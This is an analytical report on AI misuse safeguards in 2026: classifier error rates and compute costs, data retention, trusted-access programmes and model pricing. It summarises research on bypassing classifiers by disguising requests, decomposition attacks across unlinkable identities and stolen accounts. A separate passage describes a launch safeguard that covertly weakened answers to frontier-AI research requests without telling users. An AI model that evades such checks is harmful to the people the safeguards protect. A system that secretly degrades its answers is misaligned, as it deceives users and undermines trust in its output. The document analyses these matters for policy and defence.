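Anthropic narrowed the block on 7 August, after rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to spell out exemptions for benign uses, asking experts for comments and retraining the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, which helped the general public and health professionals with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which by then had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology.

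The September cut of about 60% in cybersecurity interruptions was an average per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It came partly from letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, but requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on one's own systems), writing exploits and scanning compiled software still go to Opus models. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably included the classifier it had added after the Amazon report. If so, some of the improvement only reversed the increase in false positives that the classifier had caused two months earlier, by permitting much the same activity that the classifier had blocked.

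Customers had been pressing for changes like these. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Kelly raises a less obvious drawback of the looser rules, which is that a company that did not want coding agents probing its software for weaknesses could previously count on the model to decline, and now has to enforce that itself. Kelly's employer sells tools for doing so, but the point is still valid.

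### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic describes the 60% figure in two ways on the same page, once as a cut in false positives and once as a cut in all interruptions. These quantities differ because Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the scope of its rules. Under the June rules, it was correct to block a security engineer who was looking for flaws in her own code, even though she meant no harm. Under the September rules, the same block would be a false positive. The new rules therefore removed interruptions that had not counted as false positives.

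The larger omission is the false-negative rate, the share of harmful requests that the safeguards miss. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no percentage. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, it reported that testers had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Such tests are useful, but they measure resistance only to the attacks that testers thought of, and nobody can count the harmful requests that got through unnoticed.

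A developer can estimate a detector's error rates by comparing it with another detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic added in June. After each answer, the system sends the model a short instruction to assess the conversation and write a brief report, including the type of harm and a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

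These percentages leave out harm that both detectors miss, so they are not a true false-negative rate. But Zhang and colleagues also report that the check uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so those methods did have some serious false negatives. The 1% rate that would make a blocking classifier unusable is tolerable here because the check runs after the answer has gone out, so its mistakes take up reviewers' time but do not interrupt users.

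### Computing power

Each classifier is an extra model that runs alongside the main one. Sharma and colleagues reported that their 2025 version added 23.7% to the computing needed. A developer with spare capacity can absorb that or raise its prices. If its computers are already full, the extra work means they can serve about 19% fewer requests, so the safeguard reduces access even for people it never blocks. Anthropic charges the same price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the customers it restricts don't pay extra for the safeguards.

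*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computing required for safeguards, although its first change increased the amount. The 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, so attackers could disguise an answer to look harmless when read without the question. The new work first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together, which halved the rate of serious bypasses but took 50% more computing.

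The savings came from running the better, more compute-intensive classifier only on exchanges that a lighter one flags as suspicious. The lighter classifier screens all traffic, and it can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a closer look. In the final version, this first screen is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The researchers calculate that, for an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion. To keep one odd word from setting off an alarm, they trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens.

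The finished system ran for a month, from 1 December 2025, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without blocking anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system combined their scores for those exchanges with nearly equal weight. It would have refused 0.05% of all requests.

| System | Computing, relative to the older system | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
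|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the last row is a share of the older system's cost, not the main model's. If the older system added about 23.7% to the computing cost, the new one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

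Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic, but the researchers' own version of the older system refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is thin. It had one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts, when one or two would be expected at the rate of an intermediate system that had five in 569,000. That intermediate system did clearly better than the older one, which had 13 in 695,000, and the final system may have too.

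Safeguards also make things harder for attackers, because disguising a request tends to make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a determined attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

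None of these figures applies directly to Fable 5. The January system looked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's classifiers cover several much broader subjects that many people work in. Anthropic has not published the classifiers' computing cost. It said that in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, whose projects presumably slowed down.

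### Privacy

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss misuse spread over many. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past it (an invented figure). Someone who makes 100 independent attempts then has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The obvious defence is to notice the failed attempts and close the account, which requires keeping records.

Anthropic adopted its 30-day retention rule because some misuse is hard to detect without comparing traffic over time. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, and that attackers sometimes use login details stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

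These promises did not remove the burden on customers. A bank that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its clients, change its contracts and audit the supplier. Some firms handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only cleared staff may see. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the research firm Forrester's advice to corporate buyers, warned that safety monitoring might now make customers' activity visible to the government. Harmless companies therefore gave up some confidentiality and took on legal work to help catch a few harmful users.

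Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September, keeps records of a customer's traffic in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and any alerts go to the customer. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but a customer that uses its own storage pays its cloud provider to keep and move the data. Customers also have their own staff review the alerts.

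The arrangement suits cases in which the customer is the victim, such as a stolen password or a rogue employee. It looks weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the attacker, so much depends on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were large, self-selected buyers, not a survey of the market. A small firm without a security team may find it harder than a bank would to review its own alerts.

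Anthropic planned to release the service in phases from the autumn, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until it was ready. This was good for those customers' privacy, but it meant Anthropic temporarily gave up the comparison across their sessions that it had called necessary in June. Either the risk from vetted companies was low enough to do without it, and the original rule was too broad, or Anthropic accepted some extra risk to keep them as customers.

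### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that acted without notice. It targeted requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, preserves the original system card passage on this safeguard, which Anthropic has since rewritten. In that passage, Anthropic said Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, with no fallback, but the system would make it less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

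Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Among the critics Goldman quotes, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic kept its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Anthropic's worry about an accelerating race may well be sincere, but this safeguard was less transparent than most, and it needed to be more transparent because it also handicaps competitors.

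The day after launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. In an explanation reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, and so can be released quickly with very few false positives.

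When a block is visible, an attacker knows that the wording failed and can keep changing it until he finds the boundary. To guard against this, the developer has to widen the safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests. If the system gives no sign of a block, the attacker can't tell it from a mediocre answer, and the developer can keep the margin narrow. Anthropic accordingly warned users to expect more false positives after the change, but it has not published how many more there were.

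A hidden safeguard, however, causes harms that a count of false positives leaves out. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, complain or go to another company, but a researcher who gets an answer weakened without notice may build on it or publish a test that understates the model's abilities. Everyone who works on AI would have had some reason to wonder whether a bad answer was the model's best, including the great majority whose requests the safeguard never affected.

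Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would also have been hard to test. Developers learn about many of their classifiers' mistakes from user reports, and users can't report an intervention they don't know about.

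## Can a safeguard tell honest users from attackers who send the same request?

More training can correct many of a classifier's mistakes, but it can't help when an engineer and a thief ask about the same flaw in the same code, because the text doesn't show which of them is asking. The right answer is the same for both, and whether it does harm depends on what they do with it. Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model without this context will refuse some innocuous requests and fail to prevent some misuse.

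In cybersecurity, the change from defence to attack is gradual. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, splits work on a software flaw into phases. In the analysis phase, the model searches given files and reports what it finds. A proof of concept demonstrates that the flaw is real. Engineers use proofs of concept to get bugs fixed, but some are already most of the way to a working attack. The benchmark therefore scores proof-of-concept tasks by how close they come to a weapon, instead of giving them all one safety label. The only task every safe model should refuse is an attack on a target.

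Some refusals are simply classifier errors. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code to look for patterns in new settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and getting a refusal. A better classifier can remove errors like that one, but it can't tell an engineer from a thief when both send the same request.

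### The minimum help to attackers

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, worked out how well any safeguard can perform when it must decide whether to answer before anyone uses the answer. They separate the capability that an answer releases from the evidence about how the person will use it. Evidence is copyable if an attacker can reproduce it, such as the wording of a request, a stated profession or a friendly conversation beforehand. They show that when all the evidence is copyable, any safeguard that preserves useful answers must also give attackers some minimum amount of help.

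Suppose, as a simplified case, that many people send requests that call for the same dual-use answer, and the safeguard answers each one with a probability that depends on the evidence. Let U be the average of these probabilities over honest users. If U is 90%, nine in ten honest users get their answer.

Suppose a safeguard answers 90% of honest users who send a given request. An attacker picks an honest user at random and copies that person's wording, background story and behaviour. The safeguard receives the same input it would get from the honest user, so it answers with the same probability, and across many such attackers 90% succeed. An attacker who learns which evidence is most likely to get an answer can copy only that. He succeeds at least 90% of the time, because the highest probability in a group can't be below the average.

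Judging the evidence more carefully does not lower this floor, because attackers can adapt. If the safeguard starts to favour people who mention a university, attackers will mention a university. Against an attacker who copies the most trusted evidence, the developer's best policy is to treat everyone alike, and the attacker then succeeds exactly as often as the average honest user. His success rate is therefore at least U, so it can be zero only if U is zero.

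Developers can also give partial answers. Suppose a full answer is worth 100 to everyone, and a partial one is worth 60 to an honest user and 30 to an attacker (invented figures). A developer who wants honest users to get 80 on average could answer 80% of requests in full and refuse the rest, but the attacker would also get 80. Answering half in full and half in part still gives honest users 80 but gives the attacker 65, the least he can get from any mixture of these options that 

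gives honest users 80. Finding answers that help honest users more than attackers lowers this minimum, but it stays above zero as long as every useful answer is worth something to an attacker.

The gap between 60 and 30 may be hard to achieve in practice. The usual advice for dual-use questions is to explain the general picture and leave out the procedure. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on related prompts with different apparent intentions, found this boundary unreliable because abstract answers can still reveal useful mechanisms and weak points.

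One suggested alternative to refusing attackers is to deceive them with wrong answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that plausible but wrong answers often hinder people more than refusals do, because people waste effort following them. But if attackers can copy the evidence that honest users provide, honest users will get wrong answers too, and most of them would prefer a refusal.

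### What the result depends on

Wu and colleagues describe the outcome as a trilemma, in which useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot all exist together. The 2026 releases fit this description. Fable 5 was open to everyone at launch but had lost most of its usefulness in biology, while Mythos 5 kept its usefulness but was not openly available. Shortly before, Anthropic had said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber capabilities, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. By giving Fable 5 a wide safety margin, Anthropic chose strong safeguards and accepted that they were imprecise.

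The minimum help an attacker can expect depends on the task. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits, so an attacker who wants to find a flaw can expect roughly the help a programmer gets. An attacker who wants a finished exploit gets little, and so does an honest tester without special access. Refusing to write exploits matters because turning a known flaw into a working attack has become quick. In Anthropic's tests, according to Axios, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

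For biology, the novice study found that safeguards did not meaningfully impede untrained people working on dual-use tasks, and that access to the models often raised their performance to expert level or above. The tasks were done on a computer, so the result doesn't show that they could do the laboratory work. The study also dates from February, before Fable 5's much broader blocks.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that attackers can copy the evidence honest users provide, but some evidence is harder to copy than other evidence. Anyone can claim to be a nurse in one sentence, whereas a record of a year's ordinary paid use takes a year to build. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attackers whose identities the service could not connect. None stopped them while blocking at most 1% of comparable honest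 requests. The paper concludes that an effective defence needs reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

The result is also a worst case, because it gives the success rate of an attacker who is good at imitation, and many are not. It leaves out what happens after the answer, when a developer that keeps records may notice a pattern, close the account and inform the police. Nor does it account for whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy*, a draft from July 2026, considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because they can turn to open models that are already powerful. Where that is true, blocking a request in a hosted model achieves little. Blocking achieves more when the newest models can do something that open models can't yet, which is why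 the argument over access centres on frontier models.

### Evidence that is hard to copy

Under the trilemma, developers can still get both usefulness and more reliable safety by giving up some openness. Wu and colleagues propose a trusted credential, a piece of information that is hard to copy and predicts how the holder will use the answer. In the following invented example, 1,000 honest people and 10 attackers want the same answer.

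| Rule (invented figures) | Honest people served | Attackers served |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 1,000 | 10 |
| Answer a random half | 500 | 5 |
| Answer only people with a credential | 700 | 1 |

When attackers can copy the evidence, the numbers of honest users and attackers who get an answer fall together. The credential breaks that link, but 300 honest people who couldn't obtain it go without an answer. The remaining attacker might be a dishonest employee of an approved company or somebody using a stolen account. In this example, the floor on misuse disappears only if nobody who would misuse the answer can obtain the credential.

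How well a credential predicts a user's intentions matters as much as how hard it is to fake. A paid subscription is slightly hard to fake but is almost no evidence of intentions, and a passport proves only who someone is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) therefore matches the check to the risk. Basic biology would need no check. Moderately sensitive topics would require an identity check, which costs under $2 per user with existing services and mainly serves to deter people and leave a trail for investigators. The most sensitive topics would require something like a government biosafety certificate.

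Wybitul argues that such a verification scheme is a strict improvement if it applies only to requests that the system would otherwise refuse. A user who doesn't want to be verified gets the same refusal as before, and anyone else gains an option. Safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough. But requiring checks for knowledge that is now freely available would take something away from users. Wybitul estimates that even a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The burden would fall almost entirely on people who work in the field, however.

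### The verification programmes in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes that give vetted people or organisations models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a selected group of organisations that secure critical software. The programmes that take applications started later or have grown since then.

| Programme | Who can join | What it opens | Main limits |
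|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing | Selected organisations, mostly protectors of critical software and infrastructure | Mythos models | Strict security requirements |
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Security teams and professionals on paid plans | Three levels of access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks | Approved uses only |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Advanced biology capabilities, including Mythos 5.2 | Vetting by application |
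| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | More permissive access for approved defensive work | Unrestricted models for selected partners only |
| OpenAI: life science programmes | Research institutions | Less restricted services | Biosafety, security and governance checks |

The rules are clearest for Anthropic's cyber programme. Any user of its general models may review code for security, fix known problems, sort alerts and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Anthropic warns that other work, such as analysing malware or checking that an exploit works, may be interrupted, and invites professionals whose work is blocked to apply to the programme. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme had one level of access until 6 October and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three levels and includes Mythos models from 5.1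 onwards. It is open to subscribers on individual and company plans, but not to free users.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent to one applicant in September, limits the reduced blocking to the uses that the applicant described. The approval covers only one of the applicant's Anthropic accounts, so a team that uses several must apply for each. Anthropic monitors the use and can narrow or revoke the approval. Some activities stay blocked even for approved members, including the infrastructure that attackers use to control hacked machines, mass theft of data and ransomware.

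Monitoring brings back part of the original problem. When an approved member asks for an exploit, the system has to judge whether the request is part of the approved work, and an impostor using the account can word the request to make it seem so. The credential still reduces the number of people who can try, and Anthropic knows whose account was used.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for life scientists that costs the same as Fable 5.2 and by default still requires customers to accept 30-day data retention. Vetted users benefit much more on some tasks than on others. On a benchmark of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards barely affected performance. For protein design, Anthropic reports only the Mythos score, 85.1%, because Fable's safeguards intervene.

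OpenAI took a similar approach. According to Leicht, its Daybreak initiative included a commitment to a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model reportedly comparable to Mythos. According to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026), OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders more permissive access for approved defensive work. Axios reported in June that the unrestricted models go only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

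OpenAI's requirements for biologists are more detailed. *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation, and to show that the research fits the organisation's mission. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement, and also considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards can seriously hinder some researchers with beneficial projects.

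There are few figures on membership. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Outsiders have little information about the programmes that take applications, so they can't tell whether the vetting turns away many applicants or hardly any. That makes it hard to judge how much protection the programmes provide or how many honest people they exclude.

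Some defenders may not need direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk is highest when users can steer the model, and much lower when they receive only a specific product, such as a patch or an alert. The company let Enterprise plan customers scan their code with Mythos 5, began building the model into partners' security tools and set up a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source software. In terms of the earlier example, a suggested patch is worth more to a defender than to an attacker.

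That gain is smaller for open-source software. A list of flaws in a company's private code is useful mainly to people who have the code. But anyone can copy a public project, so having the code is poor evidence that a person is responsible for it. A patch also shows a careful reader where the flaw was.

### Delays, impostors and stolen accounts

Vetting takes time, and defenders can't always predict when they will need it. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, stolen credentials and moved through its systems. When the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, commercial frontier models blocked the work, presumably because the records were full of attack commands. An open-weight model, GLM 5.2, running on local machines,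 finished the analysis in hours without sending any of the attacker's data outside the company.

Security teams might avoid this by applying for approval before they need it, but most victims of a breach don't know in advance that they will be one. The case also shows that a blocked defender could get good results from a model anybody can download, which an attacker could have used too.

The programmes were slow to open. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it planned a broader trusted access programme, but Axios reported that there was no clear timeline. Mythos models joined the Cyber Verification Program's access levels almost four months later. Competitors match models of this class within months, so the delay took up a large part of their useful life.

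Once a developer limits access to approved users, attackers will try to get in with someone else's credentials. Suppose a programme has 5,000 approved accounts and thieves take over one in 500 each year (invented figures). That gives them ten accounts, and they may need only one. The developer can monitor accounts to shorten the time a stolen one stays useful, but every new member adds another account to steal. Small firms often have weaker security than banks, so admitting them to make a programme fairer may also make it easier to break into.

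Impostors can also invent an identity instead of stealing a real one. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes identity checks that many services could reuse, so that people would not have to send their documents to each one. One limitation it lists is that applicants could learn which proofs unlock which capabilities and easily fabricate weak ones. The remedy is to demand stronger proofs and check that they are independent of each other, which also places a greater burden on honest applicants.

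### Who is left out

The people most likely to fail the checks are not the most dangerous ones. A student or independent researcher may have good reasons to ask about a toxin but belong to no institution whose mission OpenAI can compare with the request. Small firms may be unable to apply through the tools they use. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user asks how to join the Anthropic programme through Cursor and learns that only Enterprise teams can. The user might still be able to apply to Anthropic directly, but would then have to change tools. By contrast, George Liu, a blogger who enrolled in OpenAI's cyber programme and then applied to Anthropic's, notes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that vetted individuals and organisations are both eligible.

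Foreign users face a further obstacle because certificates differ between countries. Wybitul warns that checks based on documents unavailable in some countries could shut out legitimate researchers, and suggests working with regional authorities and approving people manually in the meantime. The identity proposal makes a related point about notaries and public registers. Somebody has to decide which roles in different countries are equivalent before a system can treat them as such.

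Wybitul's claim of a strict improvement is a partial answer. People outside the programme can still do everything they could do before, but security firms compete with each other, and a firm can lose customers because a rival gained access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. A company that sells AI and decides which security firms may use the best version has power over the security market, even if it never abuses that power. It also has a commercial reason to approve large customers first.

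Leicht expects exclusion to spread well beyond cybersecurity. He wrote in the weeks after the first Mythos announcement, when companies and allied governments had seen that the partners were a limited selection of American corporations. He expects access to be scarce for three reasons. Developers will restrict it to prevent misuse and to stop rivals from distilling their models. They will not have enough computing power for everyone. And the US government, once it has a formal role, will use access as a bargaining chip, just as it has already tied trade negotiations to intelligence sharing. He predicts that each new model will go first to the security agencies, then to trusted American defenders, then to firms that pass strict identity checks, while everyone else uses it through limited products.

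Events since then support some of this. The June order against foreign nationals showed that access could end overnight for reasons of state, and Anthropic's August plan to deliver Mythos through security products closely resembles the limited products Leicht described. But Fable 5 went on general sale two months after the Mythos announcement, and Glasswing expanded abroad. Only some subjects are restricted to the vetted version, and most of what customers buy a frontier model for did not require vetting.

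Rather than have developers simply open up access, Leicht wants to make the world harder to attack, so that there is less reason to restrict it. He also wants far more data centres, and proposes that American allies offer them cheap energy in return for contracts that guarantee frontier access. A company that broke its contract would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. This could work for countries with spare energy but does little for others, and it relies on technology companies lobbying Washington successfully if the government orders them to cut a country off.

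The Stimson Center objects more strongly to restriction itself. It argues that gated releases concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and gain only a little time. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier, and infers that an open equivalent of Mythos would exist within a year. It therefore argues that governments should focus on patching and resilience, and it criticises the US administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget.

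Provos gives some evidence for this view. In his analysis of 70 breaches, three established measures (hardware-backed logins, control over which programs may run, and blocking outgoing connections by default) could have prevented or seriously impeded more than 65% of them. These measures do not depend on who has access to which model.

A delay of six to nine months can be valuable. Anthropic's stated purpose for Glasswing was to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but points out that finding flaws does not fix them, so the disagreement is largely about whether defenders use the time well. The Center's claim that restriction diverts resources from resilience is harder to accept, because the main cost of a gated release is the developer's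 lost sales, and a government can restrict access and pay for patching at the same time.

Full openness does not avoid the trilemma either. A downloadable model without working safeguards is available to everyone and helps attackers as much as honest users. The Stimson Center's position is reasonable only if better defences outside the model keep the resulting harm tolerable.

### Who should run the tiers

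Toh and Jain accept that the most capable systems need vetted access, but would take the decision away from the companies. They consider three arrangements. Developers can assign their own systems to a tier, which is quick but lacks independent verification. Governments can set thresholds in law, which is authoritative but slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certifies the tier. An international standards body would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does with technical standards for the internet.

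The body would judge a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where it is used, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. It would then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. A developer could not lower the tier by declaring an educational purpose, and the body would audit such declarations. Good safeguards would give a system the widest access its tier permits, but would not lower its tier.

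That last rule is a serious weakness. It would have kept Fable 5 off general sale no matter how good its classifiers were, even though most of its users don't ask about anything dangerous. A body that assigned tiers to kinds of request, as Wybitul's scheme does, could leave ordinary use open and vet the rest.

Moving the decision to a regulator would deal with the conflict of interest, since an independent body gains nothing from approving a large customer before a small one. The regulator could also publish its rules, hear appeals and require all developers to honor a revocation by any one of them, so that a rejected impostor could no longer try the next developer. But its evidence would be no better, because it would face the same forged documents and stolen accounts, and it would have to decide which foreign certificates to trust.

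Leicht points out that an agency such as the National Security Agency, which collects software flaws for its own use, might want to know which flaws a new model can find before the public can patch them. An American regulator that answered to the same government would be poorly placed to refuse the agency, and users abroad would have little say in the regulator's decisions. Toh and Jain's international standards body could write common criteria, but each country's own regulator would still decide who gets access.

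## Why do the newest models cost so much while slightly older ones are cheap?

Most customers never need vetting, so price and usage limits decide how much of a frontier model they get. Prices vary widely even within one company. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best general model, and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, its smallest. Yet according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the previous Luna performed about as well as the best models of a year earlier, at roughly 6% of their cost per task.

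### What a price has to cover

A developer pays to train a model before selling access to it, then pays for computing every time a customer sends a request. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts Anthropic's total spending at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, based these estimates on press reports of Anthropic's projections for 2025, which put revenue at $4.5 billion.

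On these figures, serving customers took 60 cents of each dollar Anthropic earned. The other 40 cents came to $1.8 billion, less than half of what the company spent on research computing. Staff and everything else cost another $2.9 billion, and investors made up the difference. Anthropic's prices were therefore well above the cost of answering a request but far too low to cover the company's total spending.

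The training run that produces the finished model is only part of what a developer spends on research, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest presumably goes to experiments and unreleased models. The cost of training also grows about 3.5-fold each year, according to Epoch AI (2026). A developer that spent $1 billion on this year's model (an invented figure) would need about $3.5 billion for next year's, so earning back the first billion would not be enough to keep it at the frontier.

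When a developer's computers are full, each request also takes the place of another. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour on a group of chips can produce either 1 million tokens from a large model or 5 million from a small one that sells for $10 per million. The small model would bring in $50, so the developer earns less than it could if it sells the large model's tokens for under $50 per million, however little the electricity costs. Computing power was scarce in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, about as much as it had expected to spend on everything in 2025.

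### The same ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to match that score. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold instead of nearly ninefold, which is still a rate of about fivefold a year.

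The cost of a given task falls because developers train small models to imitate the answers of large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, write better software for running them and buy better chips. At the fast end of Epoch's range, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At the slow end, it would cost $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

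The range may overstate how fast prices fall. Small models trained by imitation do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle in use, and models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents. Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but now calls that estimate less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have trained on the test questions. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a factor of 5 to 10 a year. OpenAI's claim for Luna implies a factor of about 17, but OpenAI chose the comparison.

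Prices within a market tier fall more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability, which drops 80% to 90% a year. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which is a fall of about 47% and 36% a year. The two estimates are compatible because the models in each tier also improve, so customers get part of the gain as a lower price and part as a better model.

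### The best model does not get cheaper in the same way

Developers have used most of the efficiency gains to make their best models more capable rather than cheaper. In early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. OpenAI's best model became cheaper in between, but then GPT-6 Astra launched at twice GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price for input. Tunguz (2026), an investor, charts the same fall and rise. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs $4 and $20, while its older Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 and $12 for all but the longest requests.

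Anthropic is a partial exception. Opus 4.1, its best model in the summer of 2025, cost $15 and $75, and Fable 5.2 costs about half that. But the restricted Mythos Preview of April 2026 cost more than either.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why both trends can continue. The paper is about training costs, but its reasoning also applies to prices. When training becomes more efficient, more organisations can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and every organisation can get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then almost anyone could do it, but the companies with the largest budgets had moved on to things nobody else could do. Those companies have little or no competition for a while.

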